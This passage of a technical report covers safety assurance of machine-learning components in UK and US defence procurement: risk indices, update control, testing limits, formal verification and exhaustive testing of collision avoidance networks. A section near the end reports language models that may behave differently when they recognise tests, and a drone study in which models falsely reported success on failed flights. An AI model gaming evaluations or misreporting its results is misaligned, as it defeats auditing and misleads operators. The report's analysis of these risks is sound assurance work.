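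The same requirements apply to off-the-shelf products. Contractors must agree with the Ministry of Defence on the information needed to review and repeat all the safety-relevant design and analysis. For a trained model, this would presumably include the training data, settings and records. But the ministry does not automatically receive all this information, or even the full safety case. If it wants another company to take over support, it has to write delivery of the safety case into the contract.

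JSP 936 requires the ministry to have as much confidence in AI it buys as in AI it develops. If a supplier's evidence is insufficient, ministry teams may have to develop their own ability to assess the product. The directive says teams should consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. Because this is only a recommendation, a team could sign a contract without such access and later find that it cannot obtain the evidence it needs.

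Cockburn and Farrow reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) and found eight areas of difficulty. These include managing evidence, interaction between people and AI, and ethics, according to a machine-written summary, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. Cockburn and Farrow concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but that methods, guidance and organisations need further development. The Defence AI Centre has since published an *AI Practitioner's Handbook* (2026) to support the directive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

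### How the US grades software

The main US military safety standard is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). For most hazards, it combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be based on historical data.

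Analysts first identify a hazard and classify the harm by severity. Death and permanent total disability are catastrophic, permanent partial disability is critical, and lesser injuries are marginal or negligible. They then place the software function in one of five control categories. The severity and control categories together determine the software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding grade.

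| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: acts with no assured chance for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: acts, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene; or displays information that needs an immediate response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant: issues commands that another person or system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
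| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the level of rigour, which is the minimum analysis and testing the programme must carry out. If the programme leaves any of this work undone, it must record a corresponding risk.

| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk to record if the work is incomplete |
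|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | None |

An invented example is a classifier that identifies small drones for an anti-aircraft gun. If it mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone, people could die, so the hazard is catastrophic. If the classifier fires the gun by itself and nothing can stop it in time, it is in category 1 and gets index 1. It would be in category 4 and get index 3 if it instead labelled objects on a screen, next to radar and transponder data, and left the decision to an operator.

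Adding an operator does not always change the index. Suppose a display shows the classifier's warning that a friendly aircraft is approaching, and the gun fires automatically unless the operator responds at once. If the warning does not appear, the operator has no reason to intervene, and the gun fires. The display therefore belongs in category 2, and its index is still 1.

Even for the purely advisory version, the lower index is justified only if the operator exercises real judgement. An operator who rejects only one false identification in ten would still fire at 90% of the helicopters the autonomous version would have fired at. JSP 936 addresses this through training, which should help users judge when to trust a system and cover the edge cases where it is likely to go wrong.

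### What the index means for a component nobody can inspect

Index 1 requires analysis of the design and code, which a buyer who can only run the component cannot do. The standard does not prohibit the component, but the programme manager has to decide whether to pay for the missing analysis or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept a high risk. Paying may not secure the analysis if the supplier refuses to disclose anything. The users' representative must also formally agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

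At index 2, the buyer no longer needs the code but still needs the design. Index 3 is more manageable because the buyer often writes the requirements and may be able to get an outline of the architecture from the supplier. Testing alone is enough only at index 4.

Under MIL-STD-882E, testing alone is not enough for a learned component that can contribute to someone's death, in any role that affects safety, including an advisory one. This is because the standard's matrix never assigns catastrophic hazards index 4, the level at which testing alone is enough. For critical hazards, testing alone is enough only if the component is purely advisory. A redesign can reduce the amount of inspection required, but an opaque component in a lethal system will still need some information from its supplier.

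Even with access to the design and code, a programme could complete the code analysis and record no outstanding risk while learning almost nothing about what a neural network will do, because the network's weights determine its behaviour. The Department of Defense's table lists no required tasks for training data or weights.

The US Army has begun to adapt the process. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents a plan from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command for risk management, safety certification, and the capture and curation of data for AI-enabled systems. Including data is a sensible start, because training data specify much of what a learned component does, as written requirements do for ordinary software.

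The standard is changing slowly. The current version is the first amendment to MIL-STD-882E, the US Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). According to a briefing published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, working groups would look for gaps in the standard and draft a successor, MIL-STD-882F. By 2024 they had identified 62 gaps and scheduled six review meetings, according to a later NDIA briefing. If the standards council approved, the Air Force would publish 882F in increments and then decide what to put in 882G.

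MIL-STD-882E was still in use in May 2026, when the US Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) adapted its categories for an engineering test centre. The centre treats serious risks as high, so an uninspectable component with index 2 would have the same risk level there as one with index 1.

### US rules on testing

The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its intended users under realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines vulnerability and lethality. The manual draws part of its authority from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version of that directive requires realistic testing before such weapons enter service and retesting if they later change, including software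 regression tests to check that safety features still work.

The manual implements DoDI 5000.98, an instruction on operational testing that the department issued on the same day in December 2024. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the department's acquisition university, lists no later change to that instruction through April 2026, but it includes only major updates.

The Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers the earlier tests that guide development. It advises testers to study how well people work with the system, whether they trust it to the right degree, and whether it behaves unexpectedly. Developers can then change the design and the plans for its use before corrections become expensive.

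*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) assesses how well the department's policies for buying software cover AI. It counts a topic as explicitly covered if the wider set of policies gives direct and usable support, even if the core rules do not. A programme office that reads only the core rules could therefore miss guidance it needs.

### Why evidence lapses when the supplier can change the model

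All these requirements assume that the component in service is the one the testers examined. That stops being true when the supplier retrains the model or changes the software around it.

With conventional software, engineers can often limit retesting by tracing a change to the functions it affects, testing those again, and checking that the rest still works. They cannot trace the effects of retraining a machine-learning component this way, so the safe assumption is that any behaviour may have changed.

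An update can make a component less safe even when its overall score improves. Suppose the old version fails on 200 of 10,000 test images and the new version fails on 150. The new version may have corrected 150 old mistakes and introduced 100 new ones. If the new mistakes all involve people lying on the ground, the new version could be more dangerous than the old one. Crews who had learned to watch for the old mistakes would also be unprepared for the new ones.

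JSP 936 requires teams to test both existing and new behaviour after an update. The Ministry of Defence mentions catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an ability while it learns something else. Teams must also show that performance remains satisfactory after substantial changes to the surrounding system, such as a new processor or operating system.

Configuration control means keeping track of exactly which version is installed and controlling any changes to it. Def Stan 00-056 requires a record of the build state of each delivered item, so two vehicles of the same type may have different records. Contractors must assess the safety effects of every change, planned or not, and update the safety case. They must also make it possible to go back to the previous version, as far as is reasonably practicable.

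A buyer does not need to understand a model's weights to check that they have not changed. A buyer who has the model file can calculate its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if any weight changes. The buyer can record this fingerprint during acceptance tests and compare it with the fingerprint of the file on each vehicle. This also works for an encrypted file, provided that the file contains the whole model and nothing is downloaded later. The surrounding software and settings need the same check, because a different decision threshold can alter the component's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

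The buyer is in a much weaker position if the model runs on the supplier's computers. The buyer can send a fixed set of inputs from time to time and see whether the answers change. If an update changes the output for one input in 100, then 300 randomly chosen inputs have about a 95% chance of revealing it. If it changes the output for only one in 10,000, the chance falls to 3%. Unchanged answers do not prove that the model is unchanged, so the buyer needs a contract that forbids changes without notice and a way to verify that the supplier complies.

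Freezing the model does not keep the evidence valid forever, because the conditions of use, and therefore the model's inputs, can still change. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use as data shift or adversaries adapt. JSP 936 requires teams to monitor both the operating environment and the model's performance at an "appropriate" rate, but gives no figure.

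The supplier may then need to retrain the model, which starts the process again. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for the US Department of Defense, accounts for this by dividing assurance into preparing, establishing and maintaining it. Under the framework, each system needs a plan for maintaining assurance throughout its life. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls this issue "evidence currency" and includes it among the assumptions of conventional testing that AI agents challenge.

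Frequent updates can be valuable in war, when a new enemy tactic may make last month's model useless. But they limit how thoroughly each version can be tested. If full acceptance testing takes six weeks and the supplier delivers a new model every month, the armed forces must either skip some versions or use models they have not fully tested.

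## What can be verified with and without access to the model's internals

Time and level of access both limit how much a buyer can test a learned component. There are roughly four levels of access.

| What the evaluator has | What this allows | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in service only | Counting the errors that someone notices; spotting changes in behaviour | Rare or dangerous situations that have not yet come up |
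| Free choice of test inputs | Acceptance tests, independent error rates, deliberate searches for failures | Direct evidence about inputs nobody has tried |
| Test inputs plus training data and records | Checking that test data are new; aiming tests at gaps in the training data | What this particular network does between the tested points |
| Full weights | Calculations that cover a whole region of inputs at once | Whether the requirements are the right ones |

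These degrees are not quite a ladder. Developers of open-weight language models, for example, publish the weights but often not the training data.

A defence buyer of a proprietary component will usually have the second degree of access. The buyer's testers can run the component on inputs they choose, but the supplier keeps the weights and training data as trade secrets. A buyer who wants more access has to negotiate it before signing the contract, and JSP 936 only recommends that teams consider it.

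Within the second degree, how much testers can learn depends on which outputs they see and how they can supply inputs. A tester who sees the score for each possible advisory learns much more than one who sees only the winning advisory. If the component sits inside a sealed camera, testers may have to put real objects in front of the lens, which can reduce a planned million tests to a few hundred.

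Users of commercial language models are often worse off, because the model runs on the provider's computers and the provider can change it. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a server through which 22 language models flew simulated or real drones. The paper points out that EASA's W-shaped process assumes the developer controls training, and that users of a third party's language model do not.

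EASA's draft Issue 03 treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component. According to Ramos Silva and Burke, the draft accepts such a model only up to level D and only if it contributes to no hazard worse than a slight degradation. They conclude that an operational version of their own system could not base any safety claim on the language model.

### The limit on inference from tests

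Two components can give the same correct outputs on a million test inputs even if one of them does something dangerous on another input. Because their test results are identical, no analysis of those results can show which component the tester has. More tests leave fewer inputs on which the two could differ, but the problem remains until every input has been tested.

This is a practical worry in defence because someone who tampers with a component can choose where it fails. They could make it fail only when 64 particular bits of its input have particular values. At a billion tests a second, trying every setting of those bits would take about 585 years. Tests can also miss accidental failures that occur only in a small range of inputs. Developers of collision avoidance systems have used 1.5 million simulated encounters as certification evidence, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (*Reluplex*,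 2017) consider this insufficient to prove that a neural network has no faulty behaviour.

Any claim about untested inputs therefore needs a further premise. There are four main candidates:

- The input space is finite and small enough to test in full, so no untested inputs remain.
- Failures depend on only a few inputs at once, so testers need to cover only small combinations.
- The tests come from the operational profile, the distribution of inputs in service. This supports a claim about how often the component fails, but not about any particular input.
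- The output cannot change faster than a known rate as the inputs change.

Later sections cover the first three. The fourth can turn a finite set of tests into a proof about infinitely many inputs, but it depends on a number that a buyer without the weights will struggle to get.

### A bound on how fast the output changes

Mathematicians write the premise as

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*. The left side is the difference between the two outputs, ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and *L*, the Lipschitz constant, is the fastest rate at which the output can change.

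In an invented example, a learned braking function has *L* = 2 and three inputs: distance to the obstacle, closing speed and road grip. Engineers scale each input so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the situations in which the car must brake hard. The output is the braking force, also from 0 to 1, and it must never fall below 0.5 in these situations.

Testers try every combination of the three inputs at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which takes 11³ = 1,331 tests. The tested points form the corners of small cubes, and the points furthest from any test are the centres of the cubes, 0.05 × √3 ≈ 0.087 from the corners. Since the output changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, the output at a centre can differ from the nearest tested output by at most 2 × 0.087 ≈ 0.17.

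If the lowest braking force in the tests is 0.70, the force can never fall below 0.53, and the requirement holds for every possible input. If the lowest is 0.60, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.43, and the testers need a finer grid. Halving the spacing takes 9,261 tests and halves the margin, which raises the guaranteed minimum to 0.51. The testers can run fewer tests by refining the grid only where the tested outputs are low.

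The method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs at the same spacing, the grid has 11²⁰ points, or about 7 × 10²⁰, which would take about 21,000 years to test at a billion tests a second. The margin would also worsen to 0.45, because the centre of a 20-dimensional cube is further from its corners. Restoring it to 0.17 would take about 4 × 10²⁸ tests. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, so a spacing of 0.1 would need an easily manageable 161,051 tests, though a tenth of the range is a coarse step for a quantity such as distance. The helicopter weight estimator has 350 inputs, and a camera image supplies many thousands.

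Another difficulty is that a tiny change in the encounter can flip an advisory from "clear of conflict" to "strong left", so no rate bound applies to the advisory itself. The method works only on the scores behind the advisory, and a buyer who cannot see those scores cannot use it. Even with the scores, some encounters near the boundary between two advisories will always remain unsettled, because the scores there are almost equal.

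### Where the bound comes from

Someone with the weights can calculate a value for *L*. Each layer of a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a factor that depends on its weights. The product of these factors is a valid bound, but it is often too loose to be useful. If each of the seven sets of weights in an ACAS Xu network could stretch distances by a factor of 3, the bound would be 3⁷ = 2,187. At a spacing of 0.1, the margin would be more than 200, for an output meant to run from 0 to 1. The true rate is usually much lower, and more careful calculations can get closer to it.

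A buyer without the weights could measure how much the output changes between neighbouring tests. But the steepest slope they find gives only a lower bound on *L*, and they need an upper bound. The tests would miss a narrow spike between two test points. The buyer cannot get an upper bound from the physics either. The braking force a car needs may change smoothly with speed, but the network only approximates that force and may have spikes of its own.

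The supplier is probably the most practical source of *L*. A contract could require the supplier to state a value that an independent assessor with access to the weights has checked. The buyer could then rely on that value without seeing the weights.

Buyers can also create a bound without the supplier's help by changing the component. In randomised smoothing, they add random noise to the inputs, run the component many times and use the average output. For any network with outputs between 0 and 1, this average cannot change faster than about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Setting σ to 0.2 would give the braking function the required *L* of 2.

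But noise of that size blurs each input by a fifth of its range, so braking based on the smoothed function may be poor even though the function changes slowly. Estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99% confidence also takes about 26,500 runs, and the car would have to repeat them for every braking decision.

### Searching for failures

When testers cannot prove that a component is safe, they can still try to make it fail. Three kinds of methods for doing this require only the ability to run the component.

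Metamorphic testing works without a test oracle. The tester does not need to know the right output for a given input, only how the outputs for two related inputs should compare. For example, if an encounter is mirrored so that the intruder approaches from the right instead of the left, a collision avoidance network should advise the mirrored turn, unless its designers deliberately favoured one side. Similarly, if a pump's wear readings get worse, its estimated remaining life should not go up. If two outputs violate the expected relation, at least one of them is wrong. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the outputs are right, because a network that always advises "clear of conflict" would also pass every mirror test.

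Search-based testing treats finding failures as an optimisation problem. The tester defines a score for how close the component is to failing, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, and a program searches for inputs that bring the component closer to failure. SobolBox, a black-box tool from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, samples inputs evenly across the allowed region, picks those with the most extreme outputs, and searches around them for even more extreme outputs. If it finds no violation of the requirement, it may report that the requirement holds, a result its developer calls "high-confidence but unsound".

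Defect-based testing starts from known kinds of mistakes. Testers of a pedestrian detector might list low sun, people half hidden by vans, people lying on the ground and dirt on the lens, then write tests to expose each weakness. This makes good use of accident reports and engineers' experience, but the tests may miss weaknesses that aren't on the list.

A single failure disproves a claim of perfect behaviour, however the tester found it, but finding none proves little. The results for SobolBox, a program entered in an annual contest to determine whether given networks meet given requirements, show why. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 55 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, and no more than five for any other tool.

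The organisers also scored the contest under a looser rule, which accepted a counterexample if it came within a millionth of breaking the requirement. SobolBox's count of wrong answers then rose to 437, because 382 of its 1,122 "no violation" answers were now scored as wrong. Many of these cases must be borderline, since the looser rule also increased the errors of tools that try to prove their answers. Still, the search had stopped just short of a violation hundreds of times.

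If a search program runs 10,000 tests and finds no failures, an assessor cannot simply convert that result into a failure rate. The program chose the tests for being extreme, so they do not represent the inputs the component will receive in service, and the usual statistics do not apply.

Testers can measure how good their search is by planting known failures and seeing how many it finds. The competition's SoundnessBench tests verification tools this way, using networks with built-in violations that standard search methods have trouble finding even when they can use the weights to guide the search. A defence buyer could do something similar by training a stand-in network with known faults. If the search missed half of them, finding no faults in the real component would be very weak evidence that it had none.

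### How Reluplex proves things about a network

An evaluator who has the weights can calculate a network's behaviour instead of sampling it. Each neuron in an ACAS Xu network is a rectified linear unit (ReLU). If its sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the whole network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods can solve exactly.

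A toy network shows how this works. It has one input *x*, between −1 and 1, and two neurons, which calculate *x* and −*x*. Each neuron replaces a negative result with zero, and the output is their sum. Can the output ever exceed 1? There are four cases:

- With only the first neuron on, the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
- With only the second on, the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.
- With both on or both off, *x* can only be 0, and so is the output.

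These four small checks prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs. But the number of cases doubles with each neuron, so an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, could require up to 2³⁰⁰ checks, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, avoids most of these cases by delaying the choice between "on" and "off" for each neuron. It starts with a description of a violation, for example "the intruder is straight ahead and the advisory is clear of conflict", and searches for an input that produces it. It uses the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints, and lets neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these neurons one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times.

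Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons and often settles whether they are on or off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest. If the program finds a violation, it gives engineers an input they can run. If it rules out a violation in every case, the requirement holds throughout the region.

They checked ten requirements on the ACAS Xu networks.

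| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the penalty score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41; ran out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 |
| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with the intruder directly ahead (two requirements) | 42 each | Proved for all |
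| The advice is consistent within a particular region (four requirements) | 1 each | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it advises only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated |

The first requirement alone took about 110 hours of computing. The violation in the last row exposed a real disagreement with the lookup table. Engineers had also seen this disagreement in simulations and planned to fix it by retraining. The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even for a distant intruder, so the fault was in the requirement. The usefulness of a proof therefore depends on how well the requirement was written, and full access to the weights does not help with writing it.

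Katz and colleagues also checked, for five encounters, whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advisory. For one encounter, they found such a change within 0.05 on the network's input scale and proved that none existed within 0.025. For another, they proved that no change of up to 0.1 would alter the advisory, and the proof took about four hours. Testing only a grid of samples could not have ruled out an exception between the points.

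Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its answers are not strictly guaranteed to be correct, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. Its proofs also cover only the network, not the aircraft. Proving that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in a given encounter does not show that the turn it advises will prevent a collision.

### How far verification has come

Verification tools have improved a great deal since 2017. The best ones now calculate upper and lower limits for every neuron across a region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, the tools divide the region, or split a neuron into its "on" and "off" cases, and calculate again. Graphics processors can handle many of these pieces at once.

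In the main track of the 2025 competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions with no recorded errors, producing 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it won again the following year, when the main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The 186 questions about ACAS Xu are now a routine part of the contest. They originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each.

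The competition has also begun to cover the kind of relations used in metamorphic testing. The 2026 version of its format for writing requirements can compare two runs of the same network, which the old version could not do. An evaluator with the weights can therefore try to prove that such a relation holds for all inputs, while a black-box tester can only check it on a sample of them.

Network size still seriously limits verification. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million weights, but the contest included only 18 questions about it, some of which allow just one pixel of an image to change. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, have at most 76,000 weights. Their contributors reduced the number of layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Commercial language models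 have many billions of weights. The contest's language benchmark avoids them by verifying a tiny classifier that takes in sentences that another model has already converted to numbers.

Developers can train a model to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One 2026 benchmark uses image classifiers trained this way. The best one for small photographs and brightness changes of up to 2/255 per pixel classified 85% of the photographs correctly, but the verification tool α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60% that no such change would produce a wrong answer. Even with 1,000 seconds per image, the tool could neither prove nor disprove this for 14%. Across all six classifiers in the benchmark, it was unable to decide either way for 5% of 60,000 images.

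For perception, stating the requirements is a bigger obstacle to formal verification than the computing. Most image questions in the contest ask whether small changes to one known image can change the network's output. No tool can prove that a network "detects every pedestrian", because nobody can write that requirement as a set of limits on pixel values. A collision avoidance network suits formal verification much better, because its inputs are all physical quantities and engineers can describe a dangerous encounter in numbers.

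Verification tools have bugs. To discourage and catch mistakes, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, compared with the 10 it gives for a correct one, and includes networks with known answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, in two months with an AI coding assistant. A certification authority would want strong evidence that such a tool is reliable before accepting its proofs.

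Rounding also meant that, in 2025, some counterexamples violated a requirement on one computer but not on another. Proofs about the trained model therefore depend on IMP-06, EASA's check that the installed program matches the model.

A buyer without the weights can still benefit from verification that requires them. The supplier could let an independent assessor run a verification tool in confidence and record the cryptographic fingerprint of the model file. The buyer would write the requirements, read the results, and check that the delivered file has the same fingerprint.

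### Measuring coverage by counting neurons

The weights also let testers see which neurons respond to each test. Neuron coverage is usually the share of neurons that at least one test activates. Stricter versions require each neuron to produce values across its whole range, or count particular combinations of neurons.

The case for these measures is the same as for structural coverage of code. If a tenth of the neurons stay inactive in every test, that part of the network has played no role in the results and may first come into play in service. The measures are quick to compute, require no labels, and can guide testers towards inputs unlike those they have already tried.

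Unlike most lines of code, a neuron does not serve a particular requirement, so finding a neuron that no test switches on does not help testers identify the situation they forgot. High coverage is not very reassuring either, because two tests could together switch on all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, while the network's behaviour depends on which neurons are on at the same time. Testers can also raise coverage by using random noise or other inputs that will never occur, even though this makes the tests worse.

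Another objection to coverage comes from Relusplitter, a tool that researchers at George Mason University use to make harder problems for the competition. It rewrites a network so that more of its neurons can switch between on and off, without changing the output for any input. The same tests could give different coverage figures for the original and rewritten networks, even though they behave identically. Because coverage can change when behaviour does not, it cannot be direct evidence of safety.

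Neuron coverage is therefore most useful for finding new tests. When testing never activates a neuron, an evaluator with access to the weights can calculate whether any input in the operational design domain would activate it. The evaluator can base a new test on such an input, or disregard the coverage gap if none exists.

### Language models that recognise tests

All testing relies on the component behaving in service as it did in the tests. This is a modest assumption for a small frozen network, which gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. A language model takes in a description of its whole situation, and it may behave differently if that description contains clues that the situation is artificial. These clues may include a made-up company name, an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, or a drone flight with no wind.

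The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three forms of oversight: auditing models for worrying tendencies before deployment, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents. If a model behaves better during an audit than it does in use, auditing would be less effective, and oversight would depend more on monitoring and investigation.

The second component in the thought experiment above, which matched a safe one on every tested input but differed elsewhere, is more plausible if a model can distinguish tests from real use. Such a model might not behave differently under test, but it could do so without anyone having designed it to, and more tests of the same kind would not expose the difference. This would also undermine statistical evidence, because tests that the model can recognise are not a fair sample of what it will meet in service.

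Testers can reduce the problem by replaying inputs recorded in real operations, which contain fewer artificial clues. Replay works less well for a model that acts, because its actions would change what happens next, but the recording is fixed. Testers then have to simulate the rest of the world, and any flaw in the simulation is a possible clue.

A language model's own account of a test is poor evidence too. In the drone study, the models reported success to the operator on 62 of the 124 flights that failed. Ramos Silva and Burke therefore judged every flight from telemetry and other records that the models could not alter. They also repeated 17 simulated flights that had passed, and only 14 passed again, so a single success does not establish how such a model will handle even the same mission.

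## Exhaustive testing and when every input can be tried

For a few small components, testers can try every possible input and compare each output with the right answer. If every output matches, they have proved that the component meets its specification, without seeing its weights.

### Four conditions for a proof

Exhaustive testing requires a finite number of inputs. Anything on a digital computer meets this condition, since even a 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so the practical limit is whether testers have time to try them all. Engineers sometimes use "exhaustive" more loosely. Katz and colleagues apply it to the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier collision avoidance work, although the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network can combine in about 10⁴⁸ ways if each is a 32-bit number.

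Exhaustive testing requires that the output depend only on the current input. If a component remembers earlier inputs, testers have to try sequences of inputs as well. A device with eight on/off inputs has 256 input combinations. If its output depends on the last four combinations, there are 4.3 billion sequences to try, and if it depends on the last eight, there are 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Designers can avoid this by turning the memory into an input, as ACAS X does with the previous advisory. Exhaustive testing also fails for a component that picks its outputs partly at random, because it may respond correctly to an input once and incorrectly the next time.

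A buyer who cannot look inside a component cannot tell from tests alone whether it keeps information between queries. It could be maliciously designed to count its queries and start to malfunction after the ten-billionth. Restarting it before every query, both in the tests and in service, would clear its working memory but not anything it had written to permanent storage.

Testers also need an oracle that gives the correct output for every input. A person checking one output a second would take 136 years to check 4.3 billion, so the oracle has to be a formula, a program or a table. This rules out exhaustive testing for most perception tasks, where the right answers come from people who label images.

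Finally, the program in service must be the same one that underwent exhaustive testing. Even if its cryptographic hash matches, it may give different outputs on another processor that rounds differently. The surest remedy is to run the tests on the type of computer that the aircraft will carry.

### How quickly the numbers grow

Christensen and colleagues measured an average of about 46 microseconds per query for a collision avoidance system on a workstation processor. At that speed, with one query at a time, full sweeps would take this long:

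| Input | Possible values | Time for a full sweep |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit number | 65,536 | 3 seconds |
| Two 12-bit numbers | 16.8 million | 13 minutes |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 2.3 days |
| A 7 by 7 image in pure black and white | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 820 years |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 27 million years |
| A 28 by 28 greyscale image | About 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | About 10¹⁸⁷⁶ years |

More computers help only with the smaller cases. A thousand of these processors could test every value of one 32-bit input in just over three minutes, but testing every combination of two such inputs would take 27,000 years. Each extra bit doubles the number of tests, so doubling the number of computers allows only one more bit to be tested in the same time.

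Rounding helps much more. If engineers round two sensor readings to 1,000 steps each before the component receives them, only a million combinations remain, and testing them all takes 46 seconds. The system must do the same rounding in service, so it responds identically to readings that round to the same values. Rounding suits physical quantities such as distance and speed but does little for images, because even a 28 by 28 pixel image in pure black and white has about 10²³⁶ possible versions.

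### The Safety Nets example

The strongest case for exhaustive testing of a learned component comes from the German Aerospace Center. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published two collision avoidance systems that combine neural networks with stored corrections, a combination they call a Safety Net.

The study started from two open-source programs that are simplified versions of early ACAS X prototypes, one advising turns and the other climbs and descents. Each comes with a table that scores every advisory at every point on a grid, and the table serves as both the specification and the test oracle.

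The horizontal system uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network's inputs are the distance to the intruder (32 values), its bearing (41) and its relative heading (41). Multiplying these gives 53,792 grid points per network. The vertical system has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Their inputs are the relative altitude (65 values), the vertical speeds of the two aircraft (39 each) and the time to closest approach (41), which gives 4,053,465 points per network.

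Christensen and colleagues built each Safety Net in three steps:

1. They trained the networks to pick the table's best advisory at each grid point.
2. They ran the networks on every grid point and compared the results with the table.
3. They stored the table's advisory for every point where a network got it wrong.

In use, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point and looks for that point among the stored corrections. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network. The output therefore matches the table at every grid point regardless of the network's accuracy, though a less accurate network needs more corrections.

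| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks match the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections, calculated from these figures | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte. Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that ACAS X needs if it uses only tables, and with the 512 MB of memory in the latest versions of one flight management computer.

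Testing every input would take much less time than training did. At the measured speeds, one processor would test every input to the horizontal system in about 43 seconds and to the vertical system in 28 minutes, whereas training took 77 and 269 hours respectively.

When Christensen and colleagues compared network designs, the vertical networks typically made errors on a much smaller share of points than the horizontal ones. In the final systems the reverse is true, which is hard to explain. The reversal affects how much memory the corrections take up but not the guarantee, because the sweep catches every mismatch.

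### Why they test on the training data

EASA and the UK Ministry of Defence want developers to keep test data separate from training data, but Christensen and colleagues used the whole table for training, validation and testing. In most projects this would make the test worthless, because a network can score well by memorising its training examples.

A Safety Net is meant to memorise its training data, which covers every input it can receive. It can therefore be tested on the same data, just as a teacher can check whether a child has learned the times tables up to 12 by asking all 144 questions, including the ones the child practised. Developers hold back test data to estimate how a model will perform on inputs it has not seen, but a Safety Net never receives such an input. Holding back a tenth of the grid would only leave the network untrained on situations it will face in service.

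This reasoning relies on the rounding step, which maps every encounter within the system's limits to a grid point. It would not work for a pedestrian detector trained on a million photographs, because the next photograph the detector receives will not be one of them.

### How well the result fits EASA's objectives

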